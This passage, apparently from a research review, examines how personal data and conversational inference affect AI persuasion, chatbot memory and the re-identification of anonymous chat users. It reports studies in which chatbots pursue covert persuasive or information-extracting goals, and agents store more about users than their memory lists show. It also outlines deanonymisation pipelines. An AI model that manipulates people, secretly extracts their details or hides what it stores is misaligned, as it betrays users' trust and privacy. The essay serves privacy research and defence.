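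If the effect is real, selective disclosure would not prevent it, because no credential contains a heart rate. The only protection is a headset or watch that does not share its readings.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Format | Data supplied | Outcome | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine background facts | Political opinion | +0.43 points, on top of 8.5 |
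| Salvi and colleagues | Short debate | Six background facts | Opinion on social and political issues | Odds +48.7%, not significant |
| Matz and colleagues | Written messages | Psychological profile | Influence in several domains | Positive |
| Yazan and colleagues | Conversation | Job, studies or hobbies | Confidence in invented experts | Negative on its own |
| Caffier and colleagues | Written posts | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Donations of a few cents | None in one experiment, positive in the other |
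| Wei and colleagues | Spoken conversation | Heart rate and pupil size | Opinion on everyday issues | Positive, but mixed up with the instruction to adapt |

Part of the explanation is the format. The author of a single message cannot learn about the reader along the way, so advance knowledge should help more than it does in a conversation, where the chatbot can ask questions. The debates with GPT-4 were somewhere in between. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for many facts. Choosing the right argument for the listener may matter more under such limits. Salvi and colleagues suspect something similar. GPT-4's style was the same with and without the data, so they think it may have raised different issues.

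The effect of tailoring may also depend on what the message is meant to influence. Evidence can change someone's mind about a tax, but it helps less in choosing between six cancer charities that all do good work. Donations depend on sympathy and identity, and purchases often do too. This is a reason to expect tailoring to work better for selling products than in political debates, but there is little to confirm it.

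*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that AI advertisements written for a viewer's personality did about as well as human ones, winning 51.1 percent of comparisons. In another study in the paper, the AI instead used general techniques such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and won 59.1 percent. Both studies compared AI with human writers, so neither measured the effect of adding personality data, but the AI had a clear advantage only in the study that didn't use it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes the effect of AI persuasion on real purchases in realistic shops with large catalogues as largely unexplored.

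The kind of data could also explain some of the difference. A persuader who knows that Alice is 24 and has a degree still knows little about what she cares about. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument that tailoring should fail when it relies on traits that matter little to the person, and that personality or moral values would work better. The positive result from psychological profiles fits this argument. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models the person's own reasons for holding the opinion, which look more useful than personality or moral values, and still gained less than a point.

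Finally, with only 24 participants, a measured effect must be large to stand out from the noise, so the effects that such a small study detects tend to look large even when the true ones are modest. That is a good reason to give the 0.43-point result more weight than the heartbeat study's, at least for ordinary political argument.

### What the "non-personalised" chatbot knows

A chatbot given no personal data soon gets some from the conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues left some models without personal data, so those models started without the participant's opinion or reasons, but the participant then revealed these over several turns. By the third reply, such a model might have had much of the information that the other models were given at the start.

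The 0.43 points therefore measure only the value of a head start in knowing the person, because both groups of models came to know the person. To measure the value of knowing the person at all, researchers would have to compare a chatbot that responds to what people say with one that argues at the same length and just as well but ignores their answers.

The closest comparison in the study is between a written message and a conversation. A 200-word text from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. Some of that extra effect must come from length and additional facts, and some may come from responding to the individual. If responding accounts for even a quarter of it, what people say in the chat matters about twice as much as all the information about them that the researchers supplied in advance.

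Another result from the same experiments is consistent with this. The team trained a model to read the conversation so far and choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one most likely to persuade. The model was given no profile of the person, and its choices added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of the openly available models. The gain might have come from picking replies that suited the person, but the chosen replies also contained more factual claims, so it could have the same source as the gain from the information prompt.

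*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) analysed conversations turn by turn. In the study, 266 people either read a statement on a controversial topic, debated it with a standard chatbot, or debated it with a chatbot that had personal details about them. Opinions hardly moved in any group, though they moved a little more with the personalised chatbot. The chatbot's position changed more than the participants' did, and moved towards theirs.

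Changes of position, on either side, were most likely in exchanges where the participant told a personal story. This does not prove that the chatbot exploited these participants, because people who tell stories may be more open to changing their minds. But a story about a parent's illness or a bad experience at school is the sort of personal data a persuader would want, and the person volunteers it during the argument.

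The attribute proof therefore helps Alice only modestly. It can withhold some of what a persuader would otherwise know about her at the start, but that knowledge seems to make little difference in a nine-minute political conversation. Anonymous access can withhold more, because it makes the persuader begin each session without what it learned about her in earlier ones.

### What remains untested

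None of these studies measured how much less persuasive a persuader would be if it had to start again. That would require comparing two persuaders with the same goal, only one of which remembers its earlier attempts. The eight-week experiment was long enough, but it used only brief mentions, at most one per relevant conversation. The AI in the five-day experiment had memory but no persuasive goal. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for systematic tests of personalisation and for long studies in real-world settings.

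The data in these experiments were also thin compared with what companies hold. The richest profile came from a questionnaire that took people about 26 minutes. An AI company that also sells advertising may have years of chats, purchases and clicks. Salvi and colleagues expected stronger effects from personality traits and moral values than from the six basic facts they used, and detailed behavioural records might strengthen persuasion even more. But those records might also be mostly noise, which could be why people see advertisements for a fridge they have just bought.

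A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If personal data made no difference to 49 people out of 50 but moved the last one by an extra 21.5 points, the average gain would still be 0.43 points. The participants in these studies were mostly paid volunteers discussing politics, charities or everyday questions. Probably few of them were deep in debt, recently bereaved or struggling to stop gambling when they answered the survey. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to test manipulation on people in those situations. Wei and colleagues, for example, kept their chatbot away from personal decisions about health, money and safety.

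The largest gap in this evidence is that it mostly covers argument rather than exploitation. Most of these models were instructed to argue for a position, and they did so with factual claims, some of them false. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to testing exploitation, in nine studies with 10,101 people. They gave the model a covert goal, and in one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative cues. A control group read information cards. These conditions varied the model's tactics but not the information it had about the person.

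An experiment that combined the two, by testing a manipulative chatbot with and without access to a person's private history, would be much better evidence on whether withholding data protects anyone. There is some reason to expect an effect larger than 0.43 points, because a chatbot can use the same evidence on everybody but has to learn what a person fears before it can exploit that fear.

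## What an AI system can infer from conversation alone

A chatbot could learn what Alice fears just by talking to her. Withholding her credentials may then achieve little, because she can reveal more in an hour of conversation than any ministry has on file. The strength of this argument depends on what a model can infer about her from ordinary text and whether those inferences are accurate enough to use.

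### Guesses from forum posts

Attribute inference is the use of software to guess people's traits, such as age or politics, from what they write or do. It used to require a large set of labelled examples for each trait. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) showed that general-purpose language models could do it without special training. In one example, someone complains online about getting stuck on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

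The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labeled what they could tell from them about each user's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2 percent of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8 percent) and least accurate on income (62.5 percent). The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human readers.

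These figures are less alarming than they look. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true, so the test measured agreement with human readers. The 85.5 percent also covers only the 1,066 labels that the researchers felt at least "quite certain" about, which is about a quarter of the 4,160 possible labels (eight traits for each of 520 people). The experiment showed that a model could do a careful reader's work cheaply, which was a new finding in 2023, but not that a model could find out most facts about anyone.

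The significance of each accuracy score also depends on how easy the trait is to guess at random. A random guess gets a person's sex right half the time but almost never gets their city right, so GPT-4's 86 percent accuracy on location is more impressive than its 98 percent on sex.

### Politics, personality and anonymised chats

Several newer studies report an F1 score, which combines recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 1. Recall is the share of a group's members that the model identifies, and precision is the share of its identifications that are correct.

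Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether GPT-4o could tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts on non-political topics. They used posts by 3,511 Debate.org members who had declared a party and by 1,992 Reddit users. GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit, where random guessing would score 0.5. Posts about religion, science and health revealed more about political alignment than posts about sport or music.

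The Reddit users' political leanings were unusually easy to infer because the researchers chose people whose comments had won approval in a forum for conservatives or one for Democrats, which left out moderates and people with no party. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do better.

Personality is harder to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, obtained 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained a small language model to sort each person into one of three classes on traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the best accuracy was 61 percent. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time if the classes were equal in size. For extraversion, conversations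 about relationships and personal reflection raised accuracy by 44 percent relative to the baseline. If the baseline was one in three, the resulting accuracy was about 48 percent.

The study closest to Alice's situation is *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026). The researchers collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also gave their age, gender and country. They removed messages in which people described themselves outright, for example as a single mother, and used Llama 3.3, an openly available model, to infer the three traits from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always naming the most common answer.

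| Study | Text | Trait | Result | Simple guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Reddit comments | Sex | 97.8% | At least 50% |
| Staab and colleagues | Reddit comments | Location | 86.2% | Close to zero |
| Lee and colleagues | Non-political posts | Party | F1 0.685 and 0.799 | F1 0.5 |
| Cögendez and colleagues | ChatGPT histories | Personality | Up to 61% | 33%, if the classes are equal |
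| Zaman and Garimella | ChatGPT histories without self-descriptions | Country | F1 0.86 | F1 0.26 |
| Zaman and Garimella | The same | Gender | F1 0.76 | F1 0.52 |
| Zaman and Garimella | The same | Age bracket | F1 0.51 | F1 0.23 |

The language model contributed little to the age result, since a conventional statistical method scored 0.48 on the same histories. Llama's errors were concentrated in particular groups. It tended to assume that users who asked technical questions were men and that those who wrote fluent English were American. It identified only half of the women as women, put about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country and did not correctly classify the age of any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

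A chatbot company has an easier task than this, because it keeps the messages that the researchers removed. If Alice has said that she is anxious about her job, the company doesn't need to infer it. Before any filtering, 34.5 percent of the users' 1.24 million messages contained personal information. Very few of these stated an age or a gender, but a quarter concerned work or education, and 12 percent concerned the person's mood, personality or state of mind.

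Chats can also replace some of the data that companies buy. Zaman and Garimella compared the ChatGPT histories of 212 of the Indian users with their Google searches and YouTube records. The chats revealed more about age, education and voting preference, and the other records more about gender, religion and income.

Experiments on synthetic conversations often produce higher figures, but they deserve less weight. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model read 240 such conversations and inferred only 43 percent of the possible attributes. Its first guess was right for 76.5 percent of those, or about a third of all possible attributes.

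*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives a reason to distrust such tests. Using role-played conversations, earlier researchers had inferred a user's age, gender, education and social status from the internal activity of a Llama model with more than 90 percent accuracy. Simple counts of words and letter patterns did about as well, without any language model. The role-played users' wording revealed their traits, perhaps more readily than real people's wording would.

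### Chatbots that draw people out

A chatbot can also steer the conversation to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues tested this with simulated users, because experimenting on real people would have raised serious ethical concerns. One copy of GPT-4 acted as a friendly conversation partner with a hidden goal of learning the user's age, sex and place of residence. Other copies played 20 invented people instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2 percent of the time.

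For sex alone, it was right 67.9 percent of the time, not far above a coin toss. Using role-played people may have made the task too easy, but instructing them to hide their age made it harder, since most people in a friendly chat don't try to do that.

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) compared chatbots with different instructions. When the chatbot was told to draw out users' personalities, a model's ratings of the users correlated with their measured traits at 0.443 on average. With an ordinary assistant, the correlation was 0.117. If traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.443 would put about 65 people in 100 on the correct side of the average, and 0.117 would put about 54 there, compared with 50 by guessing.

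Ordinary requests for help therefore reveal little about personality unless the chatbot probes for it. Alice cannot easily check whether it does, because she cannot see its instructions.

### What stored memory adds

Memory lets a chatbot carry both facts and guesses from one conversation into the next. In Dash and colleagues' audit of 80 users, ChatGPT saved nearly all of the entries on its own initiative. About 84 percent of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said, and the rest went further. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) describes a user who asked for bands similar to Nirvana. ChatGPT made the sensible guess that the user loved Nirvana and recorded it.

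OpenAI's documentation says ChatGPT does not save sensitive information without being asked, but Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories ChatGPT had stored about 35 percent of participants.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined health disclosures in 179,057 conversations from the same 1,057 people whose country and gender Llama had guessed. About 21 percent of the conversations contained personal health information, as did 41 percent of the 7,051 memory entries. ChatGPT had saved 95 percent of all the entries without being asked. Zaman and Hoque defined health information broadly, and the largest category was facts, such as age or occupation, that people mentioned in connection with their health. Without that category, about 16 percent of the memory entries contained health information.

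ChatGPT's notes could also record a temporary problem as a lasting trait. For instance, a question about a cough became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". This makes the record less accurate but easier for a persuader to use, since they would otherwise have to search through thousands of messages.

Both studies cover an older version of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI has since introduced a background process called "dreaming", which combines information from many conversations. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) provides more recent evidence on five commercial AI agents, from June and July 2026.

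The researchers invented two people with about 83 personal details each, including health problems, debts and family conflicts. They worked these details into ordinary requests for help without asking the agents to remember anything. The details were unusual enough that an agent could not easily guess them. They then deleted the chat history but kept the memory, and compared what each agent had stored with what it displayed in its list of memories. In a separate test, they deleted the memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked about the details directly.

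| Agent | Details stored | Details shown in the memory list | Questions answered correctly after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | None | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | None | None |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 1% |

A user who checked ChatGPT's list would have seen about half of what ChatGPT had stored. Deletion cut Claude's correct answers from 10 percent to under 1 percent, but ChatGPT's only from 35 to 27 percent and Copilot's from 25 to 24 percent.

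Text that someone else wrote can also cause an assistant to save details. When the researchers pasted in documents containing the details and words such as "remember", Copilot stored 65 percent of the details instead of 40 percent. Alice could cause this by asking an agent to summarise a forwarded email.

The audit used only two invented people on free accounts, and few real users would disclose so much so quickly. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much an agent has stored about a typical person. The gap between what agents store and what they show is more informative, because it means users cannot tell how much an agent has stored from what it shows them.

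### Whether the guesses are good enough to use

The view that conversation gives away enough anyway combines three claims:

1. A model can infer a trait better than simple guessing would.
2. The inference is right for the particular person in the chat.
3. Acting on the inference makes the chatbot more persuasive.

There is good evidence that models beat guessing on location, gender and politics, and weaker evidence for personality.

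Being right about one particular person is harder. When Llama classified a user as a man, it was right 79 percent of the time. But 66 percent of the users were men, so a persuader who assumed that everyone was a man would have been right that often without reading anything. By contrast, when Llama classified a user as living in Nigeria, it was right 99 percent of the time, although it missed a quarter of the Nigerians.

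A model's confidence ratings can also help identify which of its guesses are reliable. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence in each guess about a person's political party. It scored above 0.8 on the texts with the highest confidence ratings and around 0.5, no better than chance, on those with the lowest. A persuader could tailor messages only to people whose traits the model inferred with high confidence and send everyone else a generic message, so that fewer messages would be tailored to the wrong traits.

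A salesman would usually rather know what Alice likes than where she lives, and her interests may also be easier for an AI system to infer correctly. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) graded what AI systems stated about their users. Among the factual statements, those about interests earned one of the top two grades in 86 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for those about current residence.

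According to Desmarais, the researchers who studied personality consider the risk to individuals quite small but see major risks at large scale. A campaign aimed at a million people can benefit from guesses that are often wrong, as long as they are right more often than chance and the wrong ones do the campaign little harm.

None of these studies tested whether acting on an inferred trait persuades anyone. The closest evidence is from *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), which measured how well AI systems adapted to a user's personality. A system that had to infer the trait from the conversation improved about 40 percent as much as it did when given the trait. Two AI models scored the adaptation. The systems adapted well to extraverted users but hardly at all to introverted or emotionally stable ones, even when given the trait.

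Supplied personal data may have added so little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues because the chatbots inferred most of what they needed from the conversation. If so, withholding the text itself could make a difference where an attribute proof would not.

### Changing or keeping back the text

The simplest defence is to delete names, places, dates and numbers before the text leaves the user's device. Staab and colleagues tried this with a commercial tool, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 percent. Deletion worked best where the writer had stated a trait openly, lowering accuracy across the traits tested by 41 percentage points. It lowered accuracy by only 8 points in the hardest cases, where GPT-4 had to rely on subtle clues. Such clues can survive because the tool deletes place names like "Melbourne" but not indirect references like "hook turn", a driving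 manoeuvre associated with the city.

Rewriting the whole question can remove such clues. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that warns users when ChatGPT might infer something sensitive from a question and suggests a different wording. More than 94 percent of the reworded questions prevented the tool's own imitation of ChatGPT's memory from attributing sensitive information to the user.

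It is harder to judge how much rewriting the questions worsens the answers, because the researchers measured usefulness by how closely the new question matched the meaning of the original, not by whether the answer was as good. Suppose Alice asks which painkiller is safe with her kidney disease. If the tool removes any mention of the disease, the answer could harm her. If it asks on behalf of "a patient with kidney disease", the answer stays useful, and the chatbot has less reason to assume that Alice is the patient. But this works only if the rest of the conversation doesn't make it obvious that she is, and it would be hard to keep up through an hour of talk about her own life.

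The rewriting also has to happen before the company sees the text. Dash and colleagues trained models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the one Buterin ran on a laptop, so a good laptop could run them, but most phones probably could not.

Running the whole chatbot on the user's own computer keeps the entire conversation from the company, but the model is less capable, as Buterin found with his. Jarin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a compromise in which the most sensitive memories stay on the device and the company receives only a disguised version.

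Users can also switch memory off, as InternetUA notes, but the company may still keep the conversations under their account.

Starting each conversation anonymously would go further, because many inferences improve as text accumulates. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o a Reddit user's comments from only one non-political forum, it scored 0.61 at inferring the person's party. Combining its most confident guesses across several forums raised this to 0.80. When Llama inferred a user's age bracket correctly, it typically needed 70 percent of their history to settle on the answer, which is about 300 messages for a user with the whole study's median of 427.

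Inferring a user's gender or country usually took no more than 5 percent of their history, or about 21 messages. One long conversation could easily contain that many, so fresh sessions would protect some traits much better than others. They protect Alice only if the company cannot tell from the text that the same person has come back.

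## Whether unlinked accounts can be traced to people

Suppose Alice starts every chat with a fresh anonymous token. On Monday she asks how to word a complaint about night shifts on a dialysis ward in Freiburg. On Friday she asks for low-salt recipes for her choir's summer party. The tokens are unrelated because her device picked new random numbers for each, but the messages may still have a lot in common, since the same person wrote both, with the same job, town and punctuation habits.

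Cryptographers can guarantee unlinkability only for the proof, because they decide what goes into it and can mask anything that would repeat. They cannot mask what Alice types, since the chatbot has to read it. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) makes the same point about pseudonyms, which hide legal names but do not stop anyone from linking the texts.

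A company could use her text to recognise her as Monday's visitor or as the owner of an old account, which would let it connect her to her earlier sessions even though she had started a fresh one. It could also use the text to find her name. Experiments are needed to measure how often either would work.

### From film ratings to forum posts

Long before language models, researchers showed that a few ordinary facts can single people out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) starts from three of these results. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used only a handful of films to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in time and place were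 enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

All three worked with structured data. To identify someone from their forum posts, an investigator had to read the posts and follow up clues by hand, and few people were worth that effort. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work.

Testing this on anonymous people is difficult, because nobody can check the answers without exposing those people. The team therefore started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, web addresses and account handles, but left in details such as employers, cities and hobbies. An AI agent with web access then tried to identify each person.

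The agent correctly named the people behind 226 of the 338 profiles (67 percent), named 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. About 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to investigate, and the same work could take a human investigator hours. On Reddit, the agent correctly named 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, many of whom wrote only about generic software engineering.

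The researchers also tried the method on people whose names they did not know. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research, and proposed names for 11. The researchers judged 9 correct and rejected the other 2 because the transcripts contradicted them. Those 9 are 27 percent of the scientists the agent tried to identify and 7 percent of all those interviewed.

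### Matching accounts at scale

To measure errors properly, the team replaced the open web with a fixed collection of accounts. It took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The published method has four stages:

1. A language model condenses each person's posts into a summary of identifying facts.
2. Software shortlists the accounts whose summaries most resemble the target's.
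3. A language model compares the shortlisted accounts with the target and picks one, or none.
4. The system attaches a confidence score to each match, and the researchers discard matches below a chosen threshold.

A stricter threshold gives fewer but more reliable matches. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of matches were right, the system found 45.1 percent of the accounts, or about 445 people. An adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1 percent, or about one person. The shortlisting stage alone found 4.4 percent, so most of the improvement came from having a model compare the candidates.

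The Netflix method was built for film ratings, so this comparison is somewhat unfair to it. Lermen and colleagues therefore also ran a test on film discussions. They separated 9,781 Reddit users' posts in the largest film forum from their posts in five smaller ones, then tried to rejoin the two halves. This was much harder, and at 99 percent precision the language models rejoined only 2.8 percent. At 90 percent precision, they found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned just one film on both sides, but 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

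In the last test, the team split each Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later part, with a year between them and at least 100 comments in each. The system correctly matched about a third of the users' two parts at 99 percent precision. Of all the tests, this one is the closest to someone abandoning an account and later opening another.

### How far these results carry

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall may be too high. People who link their accounts publicly probably care less about anonymity than people who keep them separate, and the two halves of one account resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one.

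Larger collections also make the task harder. At 90 percent precision, the system found 68.3 percent of the Hacker News accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 percent among 89,000. Each tenfold increase lowered that share by about 9 percentage points. If that trend continued, the system would find roughly 45 percent among a million candidates and 27 percent among 100 million, though nobody has tested collections of that size.

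The team is more confident about precision, the share of an attacker's guesses that are correct. It argues that a careful attacker should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary people than about the test subjects. The team's results give some reason to doubt this, because precision varied from 90 percent on Hacker News to 82 percent for the interviews and 72 percent for the Reddit academics.

Precision also depends on how many targets have an account in the collection at all:

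$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi M + (1-\pi)F}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of targets who have an account there. Of those people, $T$ is the share the system matches correctly and $M$ is the share it matches wrongly. $F$ is the share of targets without an account for whom the system still gives a match.

Lermen and colleagues report that in the test on divided histories, a version of their system still found about 9 percent of findable people at 90 percent precision, even if only one target in 10,000 was findable. That would require $F$ to be about one in a million. They measured $F$ on only about 5,000 people and found no false matches, but a single one would have cut precision to around 4 percent. A sample that small cannot establish a rate of one in a million, so this result needs a much larger test.

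### Later tests

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the interview test to all 1,250 people in Anthropic's dataset, most of whom were not scientists. They verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. Without a list of the real participants, they could not tell how many matches were wrong or how many they had missed.

Wen and Li therefore generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The five best AI configurations correctly identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. The two tests used different models, but much of the gap between 3 and 48 percent probably comes from how much information about each person is on the web. Wen and Li warn that the higher figure does not describe the general population.

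Removing names from the text helped only a little. In a sample of interviews where at least one AI system had identified the person interviewed, it lowered average accuracy from 75 to 62 percent. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones lowered accuracy to 34 percent, but a user who did that would often get answers that didn't fit their real situation.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix attack on groups of 1,000 users. When the attacker knew only two of a person's films, with imprecise ratings and dates, GPT-5 identified the right person 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 percent for the original method. Claude 4.5 did no better than the original method. With eight films, GPT-5 and the original method both succeeded about 99 percent of the time. The main change is therefore that an attacker no longer needs to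 design a method for each dataset.

Ko and colleagues also worked on records closer to chatbot use. An AI agent identified 10 people from 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006. These histories were chosen because the same places, jobs or interests kept recurring in them. The agent also identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations. The conversations came from a group of at most 12 people around the researchers, so the researchers could confirm the name. The team says these cases show that such identification can happen, but not how often it does.

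### Names from a single text

In the newest method, a language model names the author of a text without searching. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words of an unpublished column to Claude Opus 4.7, which named Piper as the most likely author. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper's article in The Argument, reports the same result from a friend's computer and with a college application essay from 15 years earlier. The model did not name friends who had published little under their real names, though it sometimes named other people in the same social circle.

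Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that Tom Chivers, one of its writers, had repeated the result with a passage from his 2019 book. This test is weaker because the model may have been trained on the book. One of Piper's readers suspected that the model named Piper only because Piper was known for playing this guessing game with AI models.

A much larger study mostly answers that objection. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Their largest test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had ever been public. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and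 handled the reviews himself. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 percent of the time.

Reviewers are unusually easy to identify because they discuss the same narrow subjects in their published papers. Reddit comments are closer to what people type into a chatbot. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31 percent of the comments, nearly twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older. Accuracy was 79 percent in a forum about the programming language C++ and 13 percent in one about anthropology.

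Accuracy varied mostly with how familiar the model was with the writer. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 69 percent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year. The figure was 13 percent for people with 1 to 50 posts and 2 percent for those with none. Accuracy also rose with length, from 14 percent for stories under 500 words to 43 percent for those over 4,000 words.

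The model's stated confidence also gave some indication of whether its answer was right. Of the answers it gave with at least 25 percent confidence, 87 percent were correct. A company could act on those answers and ignore the others.

### Anonymous chats

Pham and colleagues ran the most direct test of anonymous access, using real chatbot conversations. They treated each dataset's most recent quarter as anonymous and let a simulated AI company compare it with earlier conversations whose owners it knew. This simulates everyone with an account switching to anonymous access on the same day.

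One dataset held 172,509 general conversations from 25,357 users, and the other held 3,989 conversations between programmers and coding agents. The researchers set the matching so that it mistook no more than 10 percent of new users for returning ones. It linked at least one anonymous conversation to the right account for 50 to 75 percent of returning programmers, but for at most about 10 percent of returning general users. Random guessing did so for up to 5 percent of the programmers and 1 percent of the general users. The figure for programmers comes from only about 30 people, who each had more conversations than the general users and may have returned to the same projects.

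These rates would give a company many false matches. Suppose 1,000 people use a general chatbot anonymously, and half of them used to have accounts. The company would correctly match about 50 of the 500 former customers to their old accounts, and wrongly match about 50 of the 500 newcomers to accounts that were never theirs. At least half of its matches would be wrong. With programmers, it might make 300 correct matches and 50 wrong ones.

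A company can also group anonymous chats by author without knowing who wrote them. Pham and colleagues' groups scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards groups that contain only one person's chats and include all of them. Such groups contain many mistakes, but they would give a persuader part of the history that fresh tokens were supposed to remove.

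Rewriting the messages hardly reduced the number of people linked to old accounts, even with a version of the Open Anonymity Project's own tool, which replaces names with placeholders and removes signatures, emoji and catchphrases. A person counts as linked if the company links any one of their conversations, so a defence has to work on all of them. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* describes a related problem, in which texts that are well disguised individually can still be linked when someone sees them together.

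Desai and colleagues had better results with rewriting, which cut Opus 5.5's accuracy at naming authors from 16.8 to 10.4 percent on Reddit comments and from about 41 to 15 percent on private reviews. Authors very familiar to the model were still easy to name.

### What a name gives a persuader

A persuader who knows someone's name can look up records stored elsewhere. If a company matched Alice's chat to her LinkedIn page, it could find out who employs her and buy whatever data brokers hold about her. Lermen and colleagues list "hyper-targeted advertising" and personalised scams among the likely uses of such matching. Ko and colleagues also point out that once a search history has a name attached, its queries about illness, debt or family crises become part of that person's record. Other sites could then obtain what Alice told an anonymous chatbot about her overdraft.

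It is less clear that the name would make the chatbot itself more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, having data about a person in advance added less than half a percentage point to the persuasive effect, and none of the re-identification studies tested persuasion. A chatbot can also get much of the useful information from the conversation. Outside records would matter most when they contain something she would never tell it, such as a missed mortgage payment.

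For that reason, her old chatbot account may be more useful to a persuader than her name. It could show what she worries about and which arguments worked on her before, and the company that runs the chatbot already has it. Matching her to that account requires no web search or data broker.

In Wen and Li's tests, when the right person appeared in the search results but the AI still got the answer wrong, it named a specific stranger about four times out of five. A persuader who used the stranger's record would tailor its message to the wrong person, which in one of the charity experiments worked less well than not tailoring it.

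An advertiser or fraudster could easily afford $1 to $4 per profile to investigate one wealthy customer, but investigating everyone would be less attractive. If only 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded, as in the full set of interviews, each correct name would cost roughly $30 to $120. A seller might recover that cost on a mortgage, but not on a low-priced product such as shampoo. Asking a model to name the author of a single text avoids the cost of searching, but it mostly identifies people who have published a lot.

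### One session and years of posts

The chance of tracing someone depends on how much they write in the session and how much of their other writing, or other information about them, is available for comparison.

| Text to trace | What it is compared with | Share traced | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| General anonymous chats, typically 45 words each | The user's earlier chats | Up to about 10% of returning users | Pham and colleagues |
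| Anonymous coding chats, typically 58 words each | The user's earlier chats | 50–75% of returning users | Pham and colleagues |
| One redacted interview about work | The open web | 3.4% of people | Wen and Li |
| One Reddit comment by someone new to the forum or inactive there | What the model learned in training | 2% of comments | Desai and colleagues |
| One Reddit comment by a very active user | What the model learned in training | 69% of comments | Desai and colleagues |
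| A summary of someone's Hacker News posts | The open web | 67% of people | Lermen and colleagues |

If Alice has posted little online and asks an anonymous chatbot one short question about a recipe, current methods would probably fail to find her. Her risk rises if she talks for an hour about her ward, her choir and her divorce, because each detail rules out more people. It rises further if she has spent years writing in a forum for nurses, because a company might match the chat to her username there, and then the username to her name.

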